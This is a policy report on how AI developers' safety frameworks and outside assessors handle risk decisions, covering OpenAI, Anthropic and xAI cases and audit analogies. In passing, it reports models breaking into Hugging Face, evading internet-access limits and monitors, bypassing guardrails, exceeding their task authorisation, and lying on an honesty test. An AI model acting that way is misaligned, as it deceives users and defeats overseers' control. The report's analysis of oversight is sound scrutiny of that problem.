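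On 7 August, OpenAI had also promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test what Astra could do. Such tests can support or undermine the rating, but tests done with the safeguards off provide no evidence about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra much better than Sol at turning flaws into working attacks. This is consistent with Sol's lower rating, but does not show how OpenAI should have rated the unreleased model that took part in the July break-in.

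### xAI's limit on lying

A numerical limit can prevent disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold, but people can still disagree about which models the limit covers. According to Gallagher, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

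Gallagher describes the rule without an exception for coding models, though a reviewer would need to check this against xAI's own text. The rule's purpose also counts against an exception. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks themselves. A coding agent could mislead a programmer by lying about what it has changed. If xAI argued that MASK does not measure this kind of lying well, that would be a reason to choose a better test for coding models before release. The rule was only a week old, so there was little earlier practice to appeal to.

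xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That complies with the limit, but it is weak evidence that the model's true rate of lying is below 50%. A test would need nearly 10,000 independent questions to bring the margin of error down to one percentage point. A developer could avoid this problem by requiring the whole margin of error to fall below the limit.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

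In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the Critical-rated model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on the second.

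The framework could have led to this decision. If the new model was also Critical, OpenAI needed to show that its safeguards against misalignment were sufficient. The framework allows it to argue, among other things, that the model reliably follows instructions. That argument is weaker if the model exceeds its authorisation, so the Safety Advisory Group could have found the safeguards insufficient and recommended further work.

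But Jain's published remarks refer to a "bar" without mentioning a clause, and the framework contains no numerical limit for staying within scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet "our safety standards". It describes new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's decisions at these stages "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is weaker than the framework's rule that the group assesses the safeguards for each covered deployment.

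OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had justified the August pauses in similarly general terms. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Recent events may also have made executives more cautious. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, an incident on 20 September led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the incident.

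Executives therefore seem to have decided the matter at their own discretion, probably guided by internal standards that went beyond the published framework. Following the framework and using discretion overlap, because the framework also gives OpenAI's leaders the final decision and lets them reject the advisory group's advice. The difference matters mostly for the next model. If the framework required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the company would have to withhold another model with the same results or change its rules. But if the decision was discretionary, executives could release such a model without breaking any published promise.

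A reviewer could ask for the written criterion behind the "bar", the date OpenAI adopted it, and the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. If OpenAI set the criterion before testing and GPT-6.2 Astra met it, a rule the public could not see probably decided both cases. If OpenAI adopted or changed the criterion after seeing the results, its leaders were relying on judgment.

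## Finding out why an assessment departed from its plan

Once a reviewer has shown that a team departed from its plan, the remedy depends on why. A team that ran out of time needs a later release date, but a team that feared the result might use the extra weeks to look for reasons to dismiss it.

People who discuss these cases usually give one of five explanations, and each predicts a somewhat different record.

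| Explanation | Direction of departures | Timing | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an adverse finding | Mostly lenient | When a result nears a threshold with expensive consequences | The team double-checks alarming results but not reassuring ones |
| Release deadline | Mostly lenient, because hurried tests find less | Shortly before launches | The team cuts slow tests, whatever their results |
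| Weak measurement science | Both ways, where the team had a real choice | Any time | Outside experts with no stake disagree too |
| Honest learning | Both ways | Usually before the team knows the result | The team records a reason and applies it to later models |
| Organisational culture | Mostly lenient in a company that values speed | Any time | Several teams take the same shortcut without asking |

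Errors that underestimate a model are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Poor elicitation nearly always lowers a score, so an honest team with poor methods will also tend to make them. A reviewer should instead look at choices that could have gone either way, such as how to treat an ambiguous answer, and count how many were lenient. An unbiased team would make about half of these choices leniently. If the choices are independent, it would make at least eight of ten leniently only 5.5% of the time, and at least nine only 1.1% of the time.

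The timing of departures can also mislead, because teams run most tests shortly before a launch. Suppose a team runs 80 of its 100 tests in the last two weeks before launch, and departs from the plan in eight of those and in two of the other 20. Eight of the ten departures come in those two weeks, but the departure rate is 10% in both periods.

Comparing tests within one assessment often helps more. In the hypothetical deviation log, for example, the team cut the number of attempts "to save time" after alarming early results. That reason is plausible if the team made the same cut in all its tests that week, but if it made the cut only in the test with the alarming results, those results were probably the reason.

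### The cost of bad news

The model of incentives earlier in this report predicts that developers will be slow to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would hurt them. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, wrote in a personal post in February 2026 that declaring certain thresholds crossed would have triggered the old policy's pause or slowdown, which he thought could do the company extreme damage with little benefit to the public. He therefore felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

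Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year and cited the pressure as one of his arguments for it, so he had a reason to emphasise the pressure. But employees seldom volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under pressure, which makes the admission more credible. He is a weaker witness on whether the calls were reasonable, because he advised on the policy. Even if every call is reasonable, the pattern can be biased, for example if ten close judgements in a row go the company's way.

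Anthropic was willing to take precautions for Opus 4, but not to move to the next, much costlier level for Opus 4.6, which fits the cost explanation. OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra is evidence against it, because that rating required the company to halt development. But by then the break-in at Hugging Face had made it much riskier for OpenAI to falsely deny that the model was Critical, and the company had already paused some of the work.

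Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in its risk reports once a bad conclusion no longer triggered excessive consequences. Six months later, the company raised its risk rating for automated research from "very low" to "low". This fits his prediction, but the models had also become more capable and Anthropic had redefined the threshold. A fairer test would be to give assessors the same anonymised results under the old and new rules and compare their conclusions.

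### Release dates

The best evidence on deadlines is The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's models broke out, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security protocols.

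OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but acknowledged "a need to move faster".

The reporters saw messages from the time, which are better evidence than memories. But the employees are anonymous, and the newspaper discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The employees' warnings were about whether OpenAI was monitoring the models closely enough during the tests, and the company could have neglected this monitoring while running every capability test it had promised. The exchange therefore supports the claim that a release date outweighed a safety concern, but it does not show that the date changed a test result or that the framework required the monitoring the employees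 wanted.

The same article describes slow reactions that had no obvious connection with a launch. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats, but the report languished until the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. These cases suggest that deadlines are not the whole explanation. However, two cases are only weak evidence of a broader problem, since many large companies are slow to deal with reports from outsiders.

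### Weak science and honest learning

Some departures would probably occur even in a company with no commercial interests. When Anthropic's biological weapons trial of Opus 4 proved inconclusive, any team would have had to use its judgment. People can also honestly disagree about wording. Karnofsky recalled that some people thought Anthropic's third-level security standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access to the model weights, while others thought it did not. People who read the standard differently could assess the same safeguards and disagree about whether the company had complied.

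It is harder to tell when a developer departed from its plan because it had honestly learned something, since this is also the most respectable excuse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested a useful test in an exchange that the blogger thezvi reproduces. Brundage regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. He accepted that companies must learn some things from experience, but objected to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping and not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that the practice had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have found this out through iterative deployment.

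To apply Brundage's test to a changed assessment, a reviewer can ask what the team learned from the change and whether it could have learned the same thing without the shortcut. Replacing leaked questions with new ones makes the assessment more informative. If the team tests an old version of the model because it has no time to repeat the work, it learns very little.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. In passages that Mint quotes, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and that its approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". As far as he knew, he never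 had a colleague there with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. He wants AI companies to resemble airports, where one tired mechanic's mistake does not cause a crash. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it trained and deployed them.

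OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had just withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct", but argued that practices suited to the models of a year earlier had become inadequate because the technology had changed. If he is right, the company's safety practices could have fallen behind its models without its staff becoming careless.

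Robinson knew the reporting process as well as anyone, though Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but insisted that speaking out was his own decision. More importantly, the two OpenAI incidents he cites, as described by the Israeli newspaper Globes, are failures to contain a model, and neither shows that OpenAI skipped a promised test or judged a threshold leniently. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the second, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically.

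Robinson's account also makes it hard to separate culture from deadlines. He said he could have stayed to fight for changes, but that he and his colleagues were too busy with current projects. One way to tell them apart would be to see what the team does when a launch is delayed. If it uses the time for the neglected work, the deadline was the problem. If managers fill the time with preparations for the next launch, the cause is probably culture.

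### How NASA came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets let hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), a later edition of her 1996 book on the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that people at NASA "normalized" repeated signs of danger until they came to accept them. According to Psych Safety's summary of the 1996 book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that managers had broken no rules, and she rejected the story that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

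Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that when gas first eroded an O-ring, engineers tested the problem and thought they understood it. The next launches went well, but then the erosion returned. A second O-ring held each time, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Even the worst erosion had not caused a failure, and in Vaughan's words the staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Engineers warned against launching in the cold, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

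The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, so it followed 24 successes. If every flight had carried the same independent risk, the calculation used for Anthropic's staff survey gives an upper bound of almost 12% per flight after those successes. Robinson oversaw twelve AI launches, and twelve launches without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to 22% per launch. The true risk may be far lower, but the launches alone cannot establish that.

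Vaughan's account creates a difficulty for compliance reviews, because NASA's waivers were part of its own procedures. An AI company could likewise revise a clause, reclassify a test as saturated or raise an alert threshold, with the right signature each time. A reviewer who checked one release at a time might find nothing wrong. The process would be visible only across several releases, and the reviewer would look for the following:

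- The same warning sign recurs, and each time the assessors accept a little more of it.
- They justify this mainly by the fact that nothing went wrong last time.
- The explanations become shorter, or people stop asking for approval.
- Outsiders are alarmed by a practice that staff consider ordinary.

Some of this evidence exists. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said AI companies had often not deployed internal safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, but a model then got past its internet restrictions, which resembles NASA's cycle of fixing problems and seeing them recur. METR also based its judgment of Opus 4.6 partly on uneventful public use, alongside other evidence.

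Other facts do not fit the idea that staff had come to accept warning signs. After the new failure, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, whereas NASA kept flying. A later review found more cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected, so staff could not have come to accept them. At Anthropic, Karnofsky remembered colleagues objecting to changes in safeguards because the company would have to explain them in its next report, so those colleagues still thought a departure needed a reason.

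The emails in The New York Times are also an imperfect fit for Vaughan's theory. If executives understood the warning and put the release date first, their decision was closer to the knowing trade-off that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger. Showing normalisation would require a dated series of decisions in which the same company accepted progressively worse results. No such series is public for any AI developer.

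### Why the public cases cannot settle it

Companies choose most of what outsiders learn. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails, and that most of the results were not public. OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour. These incidents involve models rather than assessors departing from a plan, but outsiders rely mostly on companies to disclose both.

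Two invented companies show how much selective disclosure matters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient departures | 10 | 60 |
| Share that becomes public | 60% | 10% |
| Strict departures | 10 | 10 |
| Share that becomes public | 10% | 10% |
| What outsiders see | 6 lenient, 1 strict | 6 lenient, 1 strict |

Company A's departures from its plans show no bias, while 86% of Company B's are lenient. Journalists and former employees may well make lenient departures more visible, as at Company A, but companies also like to announce their precautions, which makes strict departures more visible.

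The witnesses are self-selected too. Employees who think their company is careless are more likely than satisfied colleagues to resign and write about it, and those who stay may have reasons to keep quiet. Testimony can also be too vague to identify a cause. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving.

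Nobody outside the companies has a full count of assessments, so a dozen known departures could come from 20 assessments or 2,000. Even with a full count, the shares attributed to each cause might not add up to 100%. If a team departs from its plan only when a launch is close and the result looks bad, removing either condition would prevent every departure, so each condition accounts for 100% of them.

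To do better, researchers would need a register of all assessments, including the uneventful ones, with dated plans, run logs and release schedules. They could draw a random sample and ask experts who do not know the results to classify each departure as lenient, strict or neutral. Anonymous surveys of current staff would balance the testimony of former staff.

Some comparisons could separate the possible causes of a departure. Tests in areas where the framework sets no threshold have the same deadline as the others, but a bad result has less serious consequences for the company. If shortcuts are as common in those tests as in the others, fear of the result is probably not the main cause. A team could also repeat a sample of tests under the original plan when no release is pending, which would show how much the launch had affected the scores.

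Such a study would need about 50 independent close calls to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a team that is lenient in 70% of its close calls from one that is lenient in half. One developer may not make that many in a year, so several would have to pool their records and agree on what counts as a departure.

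## Choosing, paying and constraining outside assessors

The people who judge whether a model is dangerous usually work for the company that wants to release it. An outside assessor has no launch date to meet and may notice practices that staff have stopped questioning. Readers also have more reason to believe favorable findings from an outsider.

Vague clauses and saturated tests remain problems when an outsider does the check. Outsiders also know less than the staff, so they depend on the company for information. They often depend on it for money and future work too. The value of their check depends on who selects and pays them, what they can see, how long they have, what they judge, and who decides what they may publish.

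### Who selects and pays the assessor

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. The rules already barred plants from keeping the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

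The researchers changed the audit system for 233 of the experiment's 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of these auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees. Late in that year, the colleges also rechecked some of the other plants, so the researchers could compare both systems with independent measurements.

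| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that rechecks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks exceeded it. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than appeared in the rechecks.

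Better incentives seem to explain most of the improvement, rather than better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, those taken under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

The plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where plants had reason to fear the regulator. It threatened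 closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing was not random. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay without improving their work if nobody checked it. With rechecks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

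An invented example shows how these incentives might work for AI assessors. Suppose an honest but unfavourable report gives an assessor a 30% chance of losing a client whose future business is worth 10, an expected loss of 3. Someone rechecks one report in five, and an assessor caught softening a report loses all its clients. With one client, the expected loss from softening is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the assessor is better off softening the report. With three such clients, that loss rises to 6, and the assessor is better off being honest. But if a reputation for strictness gives each of the three clients a 30% chance of leaving, the expected loss from honesty rises to 9, and the assessor is again better off softening. A central fund that assigns the work removes the loss from honesty, because clients can no longer choose their assessor.

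Gujarat's system would be hard to copy exactly. Random assignment was easy with dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a capability test. A second team that repeats a test with the same poor elicitation will also underestimate the model and so confirm the low score. A court had ordered Gujarat's audits, whereas AI developers can mostly choose whether to invite outside assessors and can stop inviting the strict ones.

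Some of the lessons still apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would partly serve the purpose of Gujarat's rechecks. The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but does not settle on one. Several contributors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

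Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. They also suggest pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to run a compliance review and handle confidential information but has little experience of frontier AI, with an evaluation firm that has that experience. These suggestions are hard to reconcile, because evaluation firms have that experience partly because they already work with developers. A company could avoid the conflict by hiring an evaluation firm that tests only its competitors' models, though few such firms may exist.

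### What the assessor can see

An assessor inside the company has the best access to information, but also has a reason to please their employer. Aircraft certification in the United States shows the risk. Good Morning America explained that, under a programme mandated by Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of certification to manufacturers such as Boeing. Some Boeing employees therefore check the company's aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

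The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

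The committee documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives, employees who acted for the FAA, failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reports that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet the inspector general also found that both organisations had followed the established certification process. Reviewers checking only for compliance might therefore have approved the aircraft. In a good adequacy review, they might have asked why software with so much power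 depended on one sensor.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and took steps against undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. The inspector general still doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify serious new risks.

The analogy has two limits. The FAA had legal authority to delegate, while AI developers mostly test their own models under rules they wrote themselves, which if anything makes the problem worse for AI. More importantly, people study the 737 MAX because it crashed. Delegated staff also certified aircraft that never crashed, and those do not prompt similar inquiries, so the case cannot show whether delegation makes accidents more common. The case is still evidence that a regulator can have the final say and lack the information it needs to decide.

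METR had more access than most outsiders when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress, and the questions from its staff survey, with details of the follow-ups. METR could also draw on an earlier review, for which it had received answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of another report. A small team at METR discussed the new material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

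Anthropic still controlled most of this evidence. METR could challenge the company's interpretation of its staff survey but could not run a survey of its own. METR could partly compensate with its own tests and the model's public record. An assessor reviewing an unreleased model has no public record to use, so it needs more evidence from the company.

Brundage and colleagues use four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors get more non-public information, trust the company's statements less and look more at the company as a whole. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth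 are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's review of the Risk Report seems closest to the first level, since it examined one argument in one report and relied partly on summaries from Anthropic. That was enough to find weak reasoning, but probably not enough to catch a company determined to hide something.

Giving outside assessors more access also increases security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room, recording which files each reviewer opens and limiting each person to what they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. These measures make it harder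 for developers to argue that secrecy rules out a serious review, but they take time for both developers and assessors.

### How long the assessor has

| Date (2026) | Step in METR's review |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shares its non-public document and the official review begins |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft of the review |
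| 27 April | METR sends the original review and an updated version |
| 8 May | METR publishes both |

The whole process took nine weeks, including 19 days for the first list of disagreements. METR was reviewing a written argument and did not have to design new tests. Opus 4.6 had been on the market for about a month when the official review began, so METR could influence Anthropic's later reports but not its decision to release the model.

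Pre-release testing can be faster if the first results are reassuring. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they raise concerns, testers spend another one to two weeks drawing out the model's abilities by hand and looking for new ways to attack its safeguards. Testing by expert teams and studies with human participants can then take several more weeks. A model that raised concerns at every tier would need more than a month of testing.

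A developer that gives outsiders one week is in effect getting only the first tier of testing. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and it was still unsure how often they miss dangers that slower tests would find. A developer could promise a minimum testing period, instead of a fixed deadline, and extend it automatically when early results are worrying. This would also give the developer less reason to dispute whether the results are worrying.

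An assessment can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, if an assessor approved a model on the assumption that users could not train it further, the approval would end if the company began offering further training. They propose occasional thorough reviews of matters that change slowly (such as governance), extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring.

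Homewood and colleagues recommend a compliance review every 12 months for all but the least ambitious companies. Annual reviews are predictable, which helps companies prepare but also lets staff behave better just before the reviewers arrive. If a planned release triggers the review instead, this tendency is useful, because staff behave best when the decision matters most. But the company will resist any finding that delays the release.

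### What the assessor judges

Even a well-paid assessor with good access cannot check everything, so someone has to decide where to look. A second experiment in Gujarat, by the same four economists, suggests that choosing at random can leave much of inspectors' knowledge unused, even though it may seem fairest.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to choose the extra inspections at random. Inspectors found more violations. According to the working-paper version, these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited. But compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the regulator's usual inspections, for which officials chose the plants.

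Officials had some idea which plants were dirtiest and inspected those more often. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers modeled these choices and simulated other policies. In the simulations, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment. The researchers also found that the officials' information was poor, so better monitoring would have helped even more.

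The two experiments are consistent. Plants in the first had been using their choice of auditor to obtain favourable reports, so removing that choice improved the checks. In the second, the checks became weaker because officials lost the freedom to choose which plants to inspect, which they had been using to find serious polluters. Officials who took bribes could have used the same freedom to avoid finding anything, so discretion is only worth protecting if the assessor is reasonably independent.

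Suppose an AI developer's staff made 100 changes to their test plans in a year, five of which concealed a serious problem, and a reviewer has time to investigate 20. A random sample would find one of the five on average, while a reviewer who followed up on employee tips and suspicious timing might find three. But the random sample would give an unbiased estimate of how common serious problems are. A sensible reviewer could therefore investigate 15 suspicious changes and choose the other five at random, so that staff could never be sure a harmless-looking change would escape attention.

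One weakness of the analogy is that Gujarat's officials dealt with many similar plants over several years and could learn which ones to suspect. An AI assessor may see only a few releases a year, each with new tests and a new model, so its suspicions may be less accurate.

The assessor also needs a standard to judge against. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to turn a framework into one. The assessor can grade each promise as written, which is cheap but leaves vague promises open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can translate each promise into specific controls, and the assessor tests a random sample of the controls and records yes or no for each. For a promise that a safety case stays accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it and a quarterly review of possible threats. In the third method, the assessor grades how well developed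 each process is on a five-level scale, which probably goes further than a compliance review needs to.

A logging rule could also make Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing risky internal models easier to check. If staff had to record the date of every decision that starts the 30 days, a reviewer could compare those dates with the publication dates. The reviewer would also have to look for decisions that staff should have made but didn't, and no checklist can fully cover those.

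Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation firm | Accounting firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Mainly documents about how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
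| Standard | The framework as written | A few controls | Detailed controls |
| Public disclosure | That the review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to failures | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package could do more harm than good. A company could choose a convenient moment, show an accounting firm its organisation chart and board minutes, and announce that it had passed an independent review. Homewood and colleagues warn about this kind of false reassurance but think a modest first review could help a company learn. That is plausible if the company keeps the result private, but less so if it advertises the result. Even in the comprehensive package, the company defines the key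 areas in advance and may decide which findings to accept before it delays anything.

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews, but reviews with public results remain hard to find. METR's published reviews of Anthropic mostly assess whether the company's arguments about risk are sound, rather than its compliance. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR agreed with it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. In the review it published in May, METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five main claims about automated research, although it agreed with four of the claims and was uncertain about the fifth.

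Reviews like these are closer to adequacy reviews. They do not establish whether Anthropic ran every test it promised, on the right version of the model and with the right elicitation. Its annual procedural review would not fully establish this either. An outsider would need both kinds of review, preferably with the results listed clause by clause.

Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report. He thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.

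### Who controls publication

Anthropic checked METR's May review before publication because the two organisations had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. The check was mainly to let Anthropic redact sensitive information, and METR could have indicated any redactions. Anthropic made none. It also had a general right to veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

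A veto can distort the public record even if a developer seldom uses it. Suppose an assessor completes 20 reviews, ten of them critical, and the developer blocks five of the critical ones. Readers then see ten favourable reviews and five critical ones, so the critical share falls from a half to a third. Readers who know that the assessor completed 20 can at least notice that five are missing. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would probably have attracted attention.

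An assessor might also soften a review to avoid a veto or to keep its access, which would be harder for readers to detect. There is little sign of this in METR's review, where METR openly criticised Anthropic's evidence, including the miscounted survey answer. But this is only one case, and METR's overall conclusion was favourable to Anthropic. The arrangement would face a harder test if an assessor found a model too dangerous to release.

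Publishing both the original and corrected versions of the review was also useful, and METR recommends that readers use the original. If assessors published only the corrected version, companies could fix their own mistakes during the review without readers ever learning of them. Companies do need a chance to correct an assessor's factual errors, and publishing both versions still gives them one.

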